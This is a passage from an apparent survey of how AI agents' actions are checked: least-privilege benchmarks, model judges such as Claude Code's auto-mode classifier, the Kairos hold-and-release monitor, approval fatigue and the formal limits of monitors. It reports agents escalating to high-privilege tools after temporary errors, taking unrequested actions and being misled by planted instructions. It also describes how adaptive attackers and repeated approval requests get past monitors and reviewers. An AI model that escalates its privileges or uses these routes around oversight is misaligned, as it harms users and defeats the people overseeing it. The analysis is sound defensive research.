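| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |

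The original measure makes several models look much more careful than they are. Kimi K2.5 usually tried the ordinary tools first but still ended up with a high-privilege tool in most scenarios. The large difference for Llama shows that the results also depend on the test setup. In the repeat, Llama often called tools that didn't exist. All of these models have successors, though DeepSeek's results on OverAct show that a newer model can make more unnecessary calls.

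People don't fully agree on how powerful a tool is, either. Parkinson and colleagues labeled each tool as one that reads, writes or administers. An independent rater agreed with their labels for 82% of a sample of 150 tools (kappa = 0.70). Most disagreements were over whether a tool writes or administers.

These tests help to show what happens after a translator makes a mistake, but they don't measure how well a model would write a policy. An agent chooses one step at a time and can react to results, whereas a translator usually has to predict what the whole task will need. Zhang and colleagues gave agents a list of permitted tools in the prompt. The agents made almost no unnecessary calls when the list was exact, but unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of extra tools on it. An over-permissive policy can therefore expose private data even without an attacker.

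The agents also tended to make the same unnecessary calls. On average across pairs of models, 76% of the unnecessary calls made by at least one model were made by both. If translators share these tendencies, a translator will often grant permission for the same unnecessary calls that the agent makes, and the monitor will let them through. OverAct doesn't test this, but the overlap is a reason to doubt that using a different model as the translator makes its errors independent of the agent's.

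### Vague requests, missing details and failed tools

Agents in OverAct called almost exactly the right number of tools for precise requests, but 2.7 times as many as the reference set for vague ones. Some of that increase comes from the strict reference set, as the ratings show. Zhang and colleagues explain the rest with a simple model of the decision. Let θ be the probability that the task needs a tool, c₊ the cost of calling a tool unnecessarily and c₋ the cost of leaving out a tool that the task needs. Calling the tool has the lower expected cost if

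θ > c₊ / (c₊ + c₋)

If leaving out a needed tool is four times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the agent should call any tool that has more than a 20% chance of being needed. A precise request makes one tool very likely and the others very unlikely, so the agent calls only that one. After a vague request, four tools might each have a 30% chance, so the agent calls all four. The researchers offer this as an interpretation of their results and don't claim that models actually do this calculation.

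The formula also suggests that a translator should require more certainty for permissions that could do more damage. If an unneeded permission to read delivery dates would do little damage, the translator can grant it even when the chance that it is needed is only 20%. Before granting permission to email an outsider, the translator should be nearly certain that it is needed, or ask the user.

Missing details have a similar effect. *FORTIS* (2026) tests whether ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, pick the least powerful skill that is sufficient. A skill is a package of instructions for a type of task, and its description doesn't state its privilege level. Tu and Tu (2026) report in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* that errors increase when a request is incomplete or its wording emphasizes convenience.

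Tu and Tu also trained a small model to avoid unnecessary privileges. On their own tasks, the share of runs in which it completed the task but used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. On kinds of task that were absent from its training but used the same test environment, all 1,020 runs were safe and successful, compared with 689 before training. It improved much less on other researchers' benchmarks. It still chose a skill with too much privilege in 49.5% of 600 FORTIS items, and on ToolPrivBench with the standard prompt it did no better than before training.

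Tool failures had the largest effect on some models. In the original ToolPrivBench study, GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool too early in 53 scenarios. It did so immediately in 5, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Parkinson and colleagues ran three small models with and without temporary tool errors. The errors raised the share of scenarios in which the model used a high-privilege tool from 8.1% to 70.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 6.1% to 87.7% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Llama's share stayed at 12.9%.

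A temporary error is not evidence that the task needs more privilege. This matters for monitors such as Progent, whose translator can expand the policy during a task, because an agent is likely to request more privilege after a failed call. A translator that reacts to errors as these agents did would propose needless expansions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the failures and stopped instead of escalating, so it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. Instructing it to use the least privilege and to retry at the same level before escalating raised this to 32.0%. The same instruction, combined with labels showing each tool's privilege, raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B completed without a high-privilege tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. With the labels alone, most models still escalated, but later.

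### When the written rules are wrong

A company that gives its agents written rules can have a mismatch before any translation begins. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, distinguish the specified policy, which the written rules express, from the required policy, which the organization actually wants. If s is a state and a is an action, the gap between them is the set of cases in which their decisions differ:

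Gap = {(s, a) : specified(s, a) ≠ required(s, a)}

A monitor built from the written rules will enforce them in these cases too, even if its translation is perfect.

Choi and colleagues looked for gaps in the airline and shop tasks of τ-Bench, the customer-service benchmark whose later version Palumbo and colleagues used to test FORGE. They found three kinds:

- The rules give examples that an agent reads as a complete list. The airline's insurance covers cancellations for "health or weather reasons", but the required policy also covers other unforeseen events.
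- The rules omit an exception. The shop exchanges an item only for a different version of the product, which leaves out a customer who received a broken chair and wants the same one again.
- The rules add a false condition. The airline compensates customers for a delay only if they also want to change or cancel the flight, although the required policy compensates them either way.

The researchers wrote 30 further tasks around these gaps. Gemini 3 Pro solved 66% of the original airline tasks but only 1% of the new ones, because it followed the written rules. PolicyBank gives the agent a set of notes on when it may use each tool. After each task, another model reads the record and a developer's feedback and corrects the notes. This raised success on the new airline tasks to 74%. Clarifications written by people raised it to 90%, so PolicyBank closed about 82% of the difference between 1% and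 90%. PolicyBank was less reliable than the human clarifications, however, with the agent succeeding in all four attempts on 48% of tasks, compared with 87%.

The developer had to explain what the agent should have done. When the feedback was only "pass" or "fail", success reached 31%, because a failure doesn't show which rule is wrong. Even with an explanation, the agent can infer the wrong general rule. After one correction about insurance, the agent allowed a voluntary cancellation it should have refused, and it needed another correction to find the rule's limit.

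These experiments can't show how often real companies' rules have gaps, because the required policy came from places where the benchmark's answer key contradicted its written rules. Other researchers treat these contradictions as mistakes in the key, while Choi and colleagues took the key as the company's true wishes. This is reasonable for testing whether an agent can learn from corrections, but a real company has no answer key and needs someone who recognizes a wrong outcome. The notes only guide the agent, so someone would have to translate them into a formal policy before a monitor could use them.

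### The assumption of a correct author

Choi and colleagues write that all enforcement frameworks, including Progent and the early version of FORGE, assume a complete and correct specification. Rashidi (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review of 39 papers. Every enforcement mechanism in the review assumes an "honest policy author", and none deals with mistakes in writing the policy. An honest author can still make mistakes, such as picking the wrong Alice. Rashidi also reports that agents take harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and that none of the access-control papers addresses this.

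Some work relaxes the assumption. Palumbo and colleagues test translated policies for errors, and Zhu and Wang's ceiling holds even if an attacker controls the translator. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) evaluates a system that grants a permission only if three sources agree: a fixed ceiling for each department, a classifier that predicts from the task's description which permissions it needs, and fixed rules that forbid dangerous combinations. The tests include cases in which the attacker has bypassed the classifier, leaving only the ceiling and the rules.

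In these designs, someone still has to write a ceiling or a list of forbidden combinations correctly, but not a new policy for every request. As with Zhu and Wang's ceiling, the fixed parts can't stop a wrong permission if the department is allowed to have it.

### An illustration with 1,000 tasks

The following numbers are made up, except that 98% is close to the best accuracy Wessner and colleagues measured on help-desk requests with only one right answer. Suppose an organization gives its agents 1,000 tasks, the monitor enforces every policy perfectly, and the translator writes the right policy for 98% of the tasks. The expected number of tasks that run under a wrong policy is

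1,000 × (1 − 0.98) = 20

A proof about the monitor doesn't change the 2% error rate of the inferred policies. If the errors are independent, someone who gives the agent 50 tasks has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% chance of getting at least one wrong policy.

A wrong policy makes a difference only if the agent attempts an action that the right policy would have treated differently. The 20 tasks might turn out like this:

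| Error in the policy | Tasks | When it causes a problem | Tasks with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-restrictive only | 8 | The agent needs a blocked action | 6 |
| Over-permissive only | 8 | The agent takes an extra action that does damage | 1 |
| Both, such as the wrong Alice | 4 | The agent picks the wrong Alice too, or the monitor blocks the right one | 4 |

In this example, 11 of the 20 wrong policies cause a problem. Most are blocked tasks, which users notice and can report. The over-permissive policies are harder to find because seven of the eight runs look normal.

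An attacker can change that by planting the same text in many documents, without needing to know which tasks have a weak policy. The attack will get past the monitor wherever the policy happens to allow it, so the one damaging run in the second row could become as many as eight.

The 20 errors probably wouldn't be spread evenly. A user who gives full addresses and file names might almost never get a wrong policy, while one who writes "sort out my inbox" could get one far more often than 2% of the time.

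## Cases the policy leaves open: model judges and human approval

A translator that cannot reliably determine whether to permit an action can leave the case open, so that a person or a model decides when the agent proposes the action. Of the monitors described above, for example, Progent can prompt the user, and Sapien can ask a language model a yes-or-no question.

### Why some actions stay open

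A policy can sort actions into three sets: A for those it allows, D for those it denies, and O for those it leaves open. A designer can empty O by denying everything the policy doesn't clearly allow, but the agent then fails at much of its legitimate work.

Some of the information needed to decide a case isn't available when someone writes the policy. The office agent, for instance, finds the annex only after it opens the report. Other information exists only in the user's head, such as which Alice they mean. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of deleting all temporary files in a project, whose safety can depend on how the user works.

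Sometimes the difference between legitimate work and an attack appears only later. In an example from *Kairos*, a coding agent follows an online guide with an instruction to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Many projects need such hooks, so a monitor that always blocks them breaks ordinary setups. But an attacker may have written the guide, and the hook may steal a private key the first time it runs.

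### Google's intent check

One way to settle open cases is to ask a language model. Google Cloud offers companies a check of this kind, called semantic governance:

1. The agent's model proposes a tool call, and a gateway intercepts it.
2. The gateway looks up the company's rules for this agent. It sends them to a policy engine along with the proposed call, the user's request and the conversation so far.
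3. A language model in the engine checks whether the call fits the request and whether it complies with the rules.
4. If either check fails, the agent receives an explanation in place of the call.

If a user asks for a summary of their calendar and the agent tries to send an email, the first check should block it. If a rule forbids automatic refunds above $75, the second should block a refund of $89. Companies write the rules in plain English, and the model applies them without first translating them into a policy language. This avoids translation errors, but the model can still misinterpret the rule or the request, and it has to interpret both again for every call.

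Google Cloud advises companies to write rules with exact limits, such as a maximum of 72 hours for a rented server, and to avoid words like "reasonable". Such exact rules hardly need a judge, since Progent could enforce them deterministically. A judge is more useful for conditions that depend on the conversation, but it can accept a user's claim without verifying it. In one of Google's examples, a marketing campaign requires a manager's approval. When the user writes that the manager has approved it, the engine allows the call, although it has confirmed only that the conversation mentions an approval.

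### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code settles many cases with fixed rules before its judge runs. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the order of decisions in auto mode, which is now the default for interactive sessions:

1. The user's own rules for allowing, asking and denying come first.
2. With a few exceptions, the agent may read files and edit those in the project folder.
3. A second model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else.
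4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file. It doesn't receive the files and web pages that the agent has read, so text planted there can't reach it directly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to make a bad decision.

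The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a value came from. If the office agent used auto mode, the classifier would receive "Alice" in the user's message and an address in the tool call, but not the address book entry that connects them. It therefore couldn't determine whether the agent had taken the address from the vendor's report.

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded what the user authorized, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The classifier runs a quick, strict check first, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

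| | Ordinary calls blocked | Unauthorized actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

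Anthropic has since published stricter guidance on consent. Under this guidance, some rules block an action whatever the user wants, while others block it unless the user directly and specifically asks for it. A limit that the user only mentions in conversation is less secure, because the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, and the sentence that set the limit may no longer be there if Claude Code has shortened a long session. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

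### Kairos: hold the action, decide later

Google's engine and auto mode have to decide as soon as the agent proposes an action. Kairos can often wait until just before the action becomes irreversible. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and checks every file operation and network request that crosses the boundary. For each effect, the policy answers up to three questions:

1. Does a rule forbid it? If so, Kairos refuses it.
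2. Do the values that steer it, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source?
3. May the data it carries go to this destination?

If the answers to the second and third questions are both yes, Kairos releases the effect. Otherwise it defers the decision to an oracle, which can be a language model or a person.

In the meantime, a file change goes into a temporary copy, as in Tether. A request that changes something elsewhere, such as one to send an email, waits at the boundary while the agent continues with a placeholder reply. A request for a web page can't wait, so the oracle decides immediately.

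In the hook example, Kairos puts the hook in the temporary copy and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key, which the policy blocks. The oracle now has evidence that the hook is malicious, so it discards the hook. But the prototype can hold only one group of effects at a time, so in a busy session the oracle may have to decide before such evidence appears.

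The oracle receives the user's task, the policy, the held effects, the origin of their values and a record of the agent's actions. It can't release anything that the policy has refused. If its answer is missing or unreadable, Kairos treats that as a refusal.

To measure what trusting the oracle costs, the researchers compared Kairos with a strict monitor that refuses every effect Kairos would defer. These are the results on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle:

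| | Attack success rate | Utility without attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Strict monitor | No measurable difference from Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

The oracle doubled the number of completed tasks without measurably weakening security. In the harmless runs, the policy itself released 83% of effects, and the oracle wrongly refused only one of the effects it had to decide. But the researchers ran each configuration only once and used simulated tools that identified the destination argument for the monitor. At a real boundary, Kairos receives only file operations and requests, so it would probably have to defer more decisions.

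The attacks in that comparison were also fixed in advance. AutoDojo's attacker instead rewrites its text over six rounds to get past the defence. It succeeded in 8.8% of cases against Kairos, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successes came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. A strict monitor would have refused the resulting effects because the policy had not authorised them. The oracle therefore accounts for up to 8.8 percentage points of attack success against this attacker. A stronger attacker could succeed more often, since this one learned only whether each attempt had worked.

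Holding effects can also disrupt the task. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, utility under attack was 37.1% with Kairos and 55.5% without a defence. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, but those that continued past two or more kept only 62%, because later steps often depended on effects that hadn't happened yet.

Kairos also defers to the oracle only in cases the policy flags as undecided. If the operator has declared the address book a trusted source and both Alices may receive the summary, the policy releases an email to either of them without consulting the oracle.

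### Judges and Anderson's requirements

A model judge meets Anderson's three requirements only in part. An agent can't alter the code of a judge that runs on another machine, but an attacker can try to influence the judge's answers through the text it reads. The Kairos oracle has to read untrusted content to do its job. Auto mode's classifier is better protected, although an agent under an attacker's influence can still pass the attacker's words to it in a tool call.

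Whether the judge evaluates every action depends on the ordinary software around it. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* lists cases in which the engine returns no verdict, such as when the model's web address doesn't match the configured pattern. Operators can also switch off the intent check. In auto mode, a user's rule that allows one shell command can let a dangerous variant of it skip the classifier. Careful configuration can close such gaps.

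No configuration can meet the requirement of complete analysis, because the judge is a neural network. The evidence that it is reliable consists of tests like those above.

The case for using a judge anyway is that fixed rules can limit its mistakes, much as Zhu and Wang's ceiling limits a translator's. If the monitor consults the judge only about actions in O, no action in D takes effect, even if an attacker controls the judge. This protection covers only the actions listed as forbidden. In the Kairos benchmarks that list was empty, because the researchers didn't want to block attacks they already knew about.

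A judge should also be compared with its alternatives, which are to refuse all open cases, allow them all, or ask the user. Refusing them all halved the agent's usefulness in the Kairos test, and allowing them all would give up the protection.

### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked through coding sessions and approved the agent's commands. Each session included one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

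The testers refused only six commands that auto mode let through, so blocking a command whenever either objected would have raised the total only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and testers who aren't working on their own code have less reason to be careful. Still, its data on ordinary use fit the same pattern. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone proves little, because most commands are harmless, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Some of those rejections are probably just requests for a better plan, but they still suggest that people engage more with a question about what they want than with a technical command.

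Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who didn't (43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents. These self-reports don't show that knowing about risks causes carelessness, but warnings alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

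Users who pay attention also need a prompt that explains the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, such as only the name of a script.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Most understood agents through what they could observe, such as changed files, and were less sure how the agent used their data or made its decisions. Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts state whether an action is reversible. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. A policy learned from such approvals would allow actions that the user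 approved only out of fatigue.

An attacker can exploit fatigue by having the agent ask again and again. If a reviewer catches each harmful request with probability h, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k requests gets through is

1 − hᵏ

If a reviewer catches 90% of malicious requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did, an attacker who makes 25 requests has a 93% chance of getting at least one approved. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports a similar figure from a simulation of human approval without a monitor. The paper proposes giving each session an approval budget and denying all further requests once it is used up. With a budget of three requests, the attacker's chance in this example falls to 27%.

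In the same simulation, human approval worked better when a strict monitor checked actions first. Asking a person to approve the most severe actions added no benefit, because the monitor already blocked the harmful ones. Asking for approval of permitted actions after the agent had read untrusted text cut average harm by 62%. The reviewer's accuracy was an assumption in all these runs, so the percentages matter less than the finding that people should review what the monitor can't decide.

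### Can users write the policy themselves?

Users could avoid many prompts by setting rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group had to approve each action, and a second had a model review the actions. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

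The group with rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action and 14.5 points less than the model. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually approved the action when asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead when prompted. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time when Yan counted the time spent writing them.

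Choosing "ask" is understandable, since a person can't decide whether to send an email before knowing which email it is. But "ask" leaves the case open, so the rule has little advantage over an ordinary prompt.

Wang, Li and Tian argue that agent security is mainly a problem of how agents and people interact. They reviewed 59 papers and 21 commercial systems as of April 2026. Fourteen of the systems let users specify policies, but formal policy languages require skills that most users lack. Products therefore tend to accept rules in ordinary language and rely on the agent's own model to follow them, as with the prompt rules that met none of Anderson's requirements.

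None of the 21 systems let users put trust labels on data, although eight papers had proposed this. According to Wang, Li and Tian, this is because users may know that a report came from a vendor, but they don't naturally reason about how a label should pass from the report to a summary and then to an email. Systems like FIDES therefore need someone other than the user to set the labels.

The review also found no commercial system in which a model checked actions against the user's intent, and cited this as evidence that human participation works better. That argument is much weaker now, since Google and Anthropic both offer such checks, and Anthropic's testers did much worse than its classifier. A stronger argument in the review is that no model, however capable, can supply necessary information that is missing from the request.

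In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems. They checked whether each system required little work from the user, based its policies on a formal foundation, and enforced them deterministically. No system fully achieved all three. Twelve proposals reduce the user's work by accepting ordinary language or predicting permissions, which brings back the translation problem. The five commercial agents they tried tended either to prompt the user often or to use an automatic reviewer that users could hardly inspect or control.

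### Authorization by pointing

People can also grant a permission by choosing the object themselves. The idea comes from capability systems, an operating-system design from the 1960s. A capability is a reference to an object that also carries the right to use it, and programs can't forge one. Handing a program a file therefore also gives it permission to open that file.

Web browsers do something similar when a person uploads a photo. The website can't search the disk, so it asks the browser to open a file picker and receives only the photo the person picks. The person doesn't have to answer a separate question about whether the site may read files.

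Franziska Roesner and colleagues extended this idea in 2012 as user-driven access control. The operating system provides trusted buttons and pickers that apps can place in their own windows. When the user clicks the camera button to take a picture, the click also gives the app access to the camera. The system must prevent apps from disguising these controls or clicking them themselves.

For the office agent, the monitor could supply the pickers. The user types "summarise the vendor report and send it to Alice", selects the final report from a list of files, and selects Alice from a list of contacts that displays full addresses. An ordinary program turns the selections into a policy:

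```
allow read_file  when path == "/reports/report-final.pdf"
allow send_email when to == "alice@vendor.example"
                 and attachments == {}
                 at most 1 time
```

The path and the address come directly from the user's selections. The ban on attachments and the one-email limit are interface defaults and may be wrong.

| Ambiguity in the request | After the user has pointed |
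|---|---|
| Draft or final report, and which vendor | Removed |
| Which Alice, and which of her addresses | Removed |
| Whether "it" includes the report itself | Removed only if there is a separate picker for attachments |
| How many emails | Depends on the default |
| Whether the agent may open the annex | Remains until the agent finds it and the user picks again |
| What the summary may say | Remains |

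No model has to guess which file or recipient the user means. The policy matches the user's intent as long as the interface displays the objects correctly and the user doesn't click the wrong one. If the contact list showed only first names, the user couldn't tell the two Alices apart.

Pointing works best for a few objects that exist when the task begins. Someone who asks an agent to sort out an inbox doesn't want to pick hundreds of emails first, and nobody can point at an invoice that will arrive next week. The user may also want the agent to find the right file, but with a picker the user has to find it.

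An attacker could also make the agent ask for the confidential price list and call it an annex. The picker should therefore show the file's real name and location and preselect nothing. A hurried user could still choose the wrong file, but they would have to select it themselves rather than just click "approve".

### Choosing between the options

The options differ in what has to work correctly in an open case, how much the user has to do, and what a designer can prove. The last column assumes that the monitor works and that every action reaches it.

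| Option | What else must work | Burden on the user | What a designer can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every open case | Nothing | No prompts, but many failed tasks | Only actions that the policy allows take effect |
| Model judge | The model's judgement | Few prompts | Forbidden actions never take effect, whatever the judge answers |
| Kairos | The oracle's judgement and the tracking of values | Few prompts, some disrupted tasks | As for a judge, and no effect becomes irreversible before its release |
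| Human approval | The description of the action and the user's attention | A prompt for every open case | As for a judge, and an approval can cover one exact call |
| Pointing | The picker, the contact list and the user's selection | One selection per object | The agent reaches only the objects selected |

A good design would use several of these together, each for the question it handles best. In the office example, the user picks the report and the recipient, because only the user knows which ones they meant. A fixed rule keeps the price list inside the company. The monitor holds the finished email while a model checks the summary for planted links or claims that aren't in the report. The model will miss some of them, but it will check the hundredth summary as carefully as the first. The evidence on approval prompts suggests that most people would not.

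## What no monitor can decide

Even if every part of the design worked perfectly, a monitor couldn't decide some cases. It observes one run of the agent as it happens, and some policies can't be enforced that way. In other cases, a legitimate request and a fraudulent one look exactly alike, so nobody can tell which one the agent has received.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program if it is about to break the policy. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it would have done with other inputs. Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Let P(σ) mean that the policy allows the run σ, a sequence of actions. P is a safety property if

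¬P(σ) ⇒ σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that ¬P(τ) for every run τ that starts with σ′

In other words, every violation happens at a definite moment, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair it.

"Send nothing after reading a file" is a safety property. Schneider's monitor for it has two states. It starts in a state that permits everything, moves to the other state when the program reads a file, and from then on halts the program if it tries to send a message.

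"Every payment must be followed by an entry in the log" is not a safety property, because a later entry repairs the violation. If a halting monitor lets a payment through, the agent may stop without writing the entry. If the monitor halts the agent at the payment, it also blocks an agent that would have written the entry. No halting monitor can guarantee that Alice eventually gets her summary either, because it can't make an agent finish.

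Schneider notes that letting a monitor return an error message instead of halting, as Progent can, doesn't enlarge the set of policies it can enforce.

Even some safety properties are unenforceable. The rule "Alice must never wait more than ten minutes for a reply" is broken at a definite moment, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. The office agent's monitor can block an email after the head of purchasing withdraws an approval, but it can't enforce a rule that nobody withdraws an approval after the email has gone, because it can only observe the withdrawal.

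### Holding actions back

Monitors can enforce more if they may suppress an action and insert it later. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, model such a monitor as an edit automaton. It would handle the payment rule like this:

1. The agent proposes a payment. The monitor holds it and lets the agent continue as if the payment had gone through.
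2. If the agent writes the log entry, the monitor releases the payment and the entry together.
3. If the agent never writes the entry, the payment never takes effect.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every renewal property that allows doing nothing and for which a program can decide whether a finite run complies. Under a renewal property, an endless run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The monitor can therefore hold actions back and release them each time the run reaches a compliant point. Every safety property is also a renewal property.

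"Close every file you open" is not a renewal property if the agent can use several files. An agent that always opens the next file before closing the last one may close every file eventually, but it always has at least one file open, so the monitor would hold the agent's actions forever. The monitor also cannot guarantee that Alice gets her summary, because it can only release actions the agent proposes, and the agent may propose none.

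*Kairos* cites this result as the reason for holding an agent's effects instead of deciding on them immediately. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate a limit of this method with email. If a program needs the reply to an email before it can continue, the monitor can't pretend to have sent the email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to undo the sending. Kairos can't hold requests for web pages for the same reason.

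### Leaks that appear only when runs are compared

Confidentiality causes a different problem. Suppose two versions of the office agent can read the confidential price list, and each sends Alice a harmless email that ends with a greeting:

| Price list | Version X | Version Y |
|---|---|---|
| Prices will rise | "Best wishes" | "Best wishes" |
| Prices will fall | "Kind regards" | "Best wishes" |

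If Alice knows how version X works, she can tell from the greeting whether prices will rise, while version Y reveals nothing. But when prices are about to rise, a monitor observes the same actions from both versions. Whether the email leaks information depends on what the agent would have written if prices were about to fall, which the monitor can't observe because that run never happened.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives such requirements a general form. An ordinary property is a set P of permitted runs, and a system whose set of possible runs is T complies if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty is a set H of permitted sets of runs, and the system complies if T ∈ H. Noninterference, the classical secrecy requirement, is a hyperproperty. So is a limit on the average response time over all runs, because one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

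Removing runs from a system can never violate a safety property, but it can create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. If only the runs that output the secret bit are kept, the output reveals it. A monitor can cause the same kind of leak if its decisions to block depend on a secret, as with the refusal that revealed a salary record to an agent.

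Monitors can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter policy that is a safety property. The rule "Send Alice nothing after reading the price list" stops version X, but it also stops version Y, which was harmless. Tether and FIDES do this by restricting an agent according to the labels on what it has read. Some of their false alarms therefore occur because a rule that can be checked on a single run has replaced a requirement about many runs.

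People can avoid part of this problem by analysing all of a system's possible runs in advance, as Dongol's proofs do. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys logics for comparing runs and algorithms for checking and monitoring systems. A monitor that collects many runs could catch version X after observing both greetings, but by then Alice may have received the information.

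### Why "what the user meant" is not yet a policy

Comparing runs doesn't help a monitor enforce the instruction "do only what the user meant." Suppose two users each type "email Alice." One means Alice at the vendor and the other means Alice in purchasing, but the agent emails the vendor's Alice both times. The monitor observes identical events, although the agent did what only the first user meant. Even a record of every possible run wouldn't reveal the difference, because no run records what the user meant.

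Let R(i, σ) mean that run σ fits intent i. A monitor can compute only functions of σ, but R also depends on i. To enforce R, someone has to replace it with a condition on events the monitor can observe. For example, if the user picks Alice's address from a list, that selection becomes an event in σ, and "email only the selected address" is an ordinary safety property.

Schneider made a similar point about much simpler rules. "Send nothing after reading a file" has the intended effect only if the formal event "send" covers every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Schneider proposed deriving consequences from the formal rule, testing it on examples and comparing the results with the informal requirement, much as the checks on translated policies do.

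### When a genuine and a forged request look the same

Writing a rule about observable events doesn't help if the deciding fact isn't among them. Suppose the user tells the office agent to deal with routine requests from the vendor, and company policy requires the head of purchasing to approve any release of the price list. Alice, who works for the vendor, writes that the head of purchasing gave approval by phone. Her address is genuine and the contract is current, but the company keeps no record of calls. The agent should send the list only if Alice is telling the truth.

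Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove that no decision rule can get both cases right. Let w be a complete description of the situation. After all available checks, the agent has an observation

O(w) = (z(w), u(w))

where z is the evidence it has verified and u is everything else, including claims it couldn't check. The observation also covers the agent's memory and its earlier conversations. A rule π gives the probability π(o, a) of taking action a after observation o. Now take two situations, w⁺ and w⁻, that meet three conditions:

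- Action a is appropriate in w⁺ and inappropriate in w⁻.
- An attacker can produce the unverified part of w⁻ without contradicting the verified evidence.
- O(w⁺) = O(w⁻).

The theorem states that, for every rule,

π(O(w⁻), a) + [1 − π(O(w⁺), a)] = 1

The first term is the probability that the attack succeeds, and the second is the probability that the agent wrongly refuses a legitimate request. To prove the result, let o be the observation that the two situations share, and let p = π(o, a). The agent acts with probability p in both situations, so the attack succeeds with probability p, the wrongful refusal happens with probability 1 − p, and the two add up to 1.

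At least one of the errors must have a probability of 50% or more. A rule that never randomises always gets one of the two situations wrong. The proof doesn't depend on how the rule reaches its decision, so it applies to a Datalog policy, a language model of any ability, and a person with the same information. A better model helps detect forgeries that differ from genuine requests in some detail, but not perfect ones.

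The theorem doesn't determine which p is best, because that depends on how common fraud is and what each error costs. Let q be the share of these requests that are fraudulent, A the cost of a successful attack and B the cost of a wrongful refusal. The expected cost per request is

q·p·A + (1 − q)(1 − p)·B

This is a straight line in p, so the lowest cost is at p = 0 or p = 1, except when both cost the same. Acting is cheaper if

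q < B / (A + B)

As an invented example, suppose the company gets 1,000 such requests, of which 20 are fraudulent, and each wrongful refusal costs $50 in delays. The best rule then depends on the damage from one leaked list:

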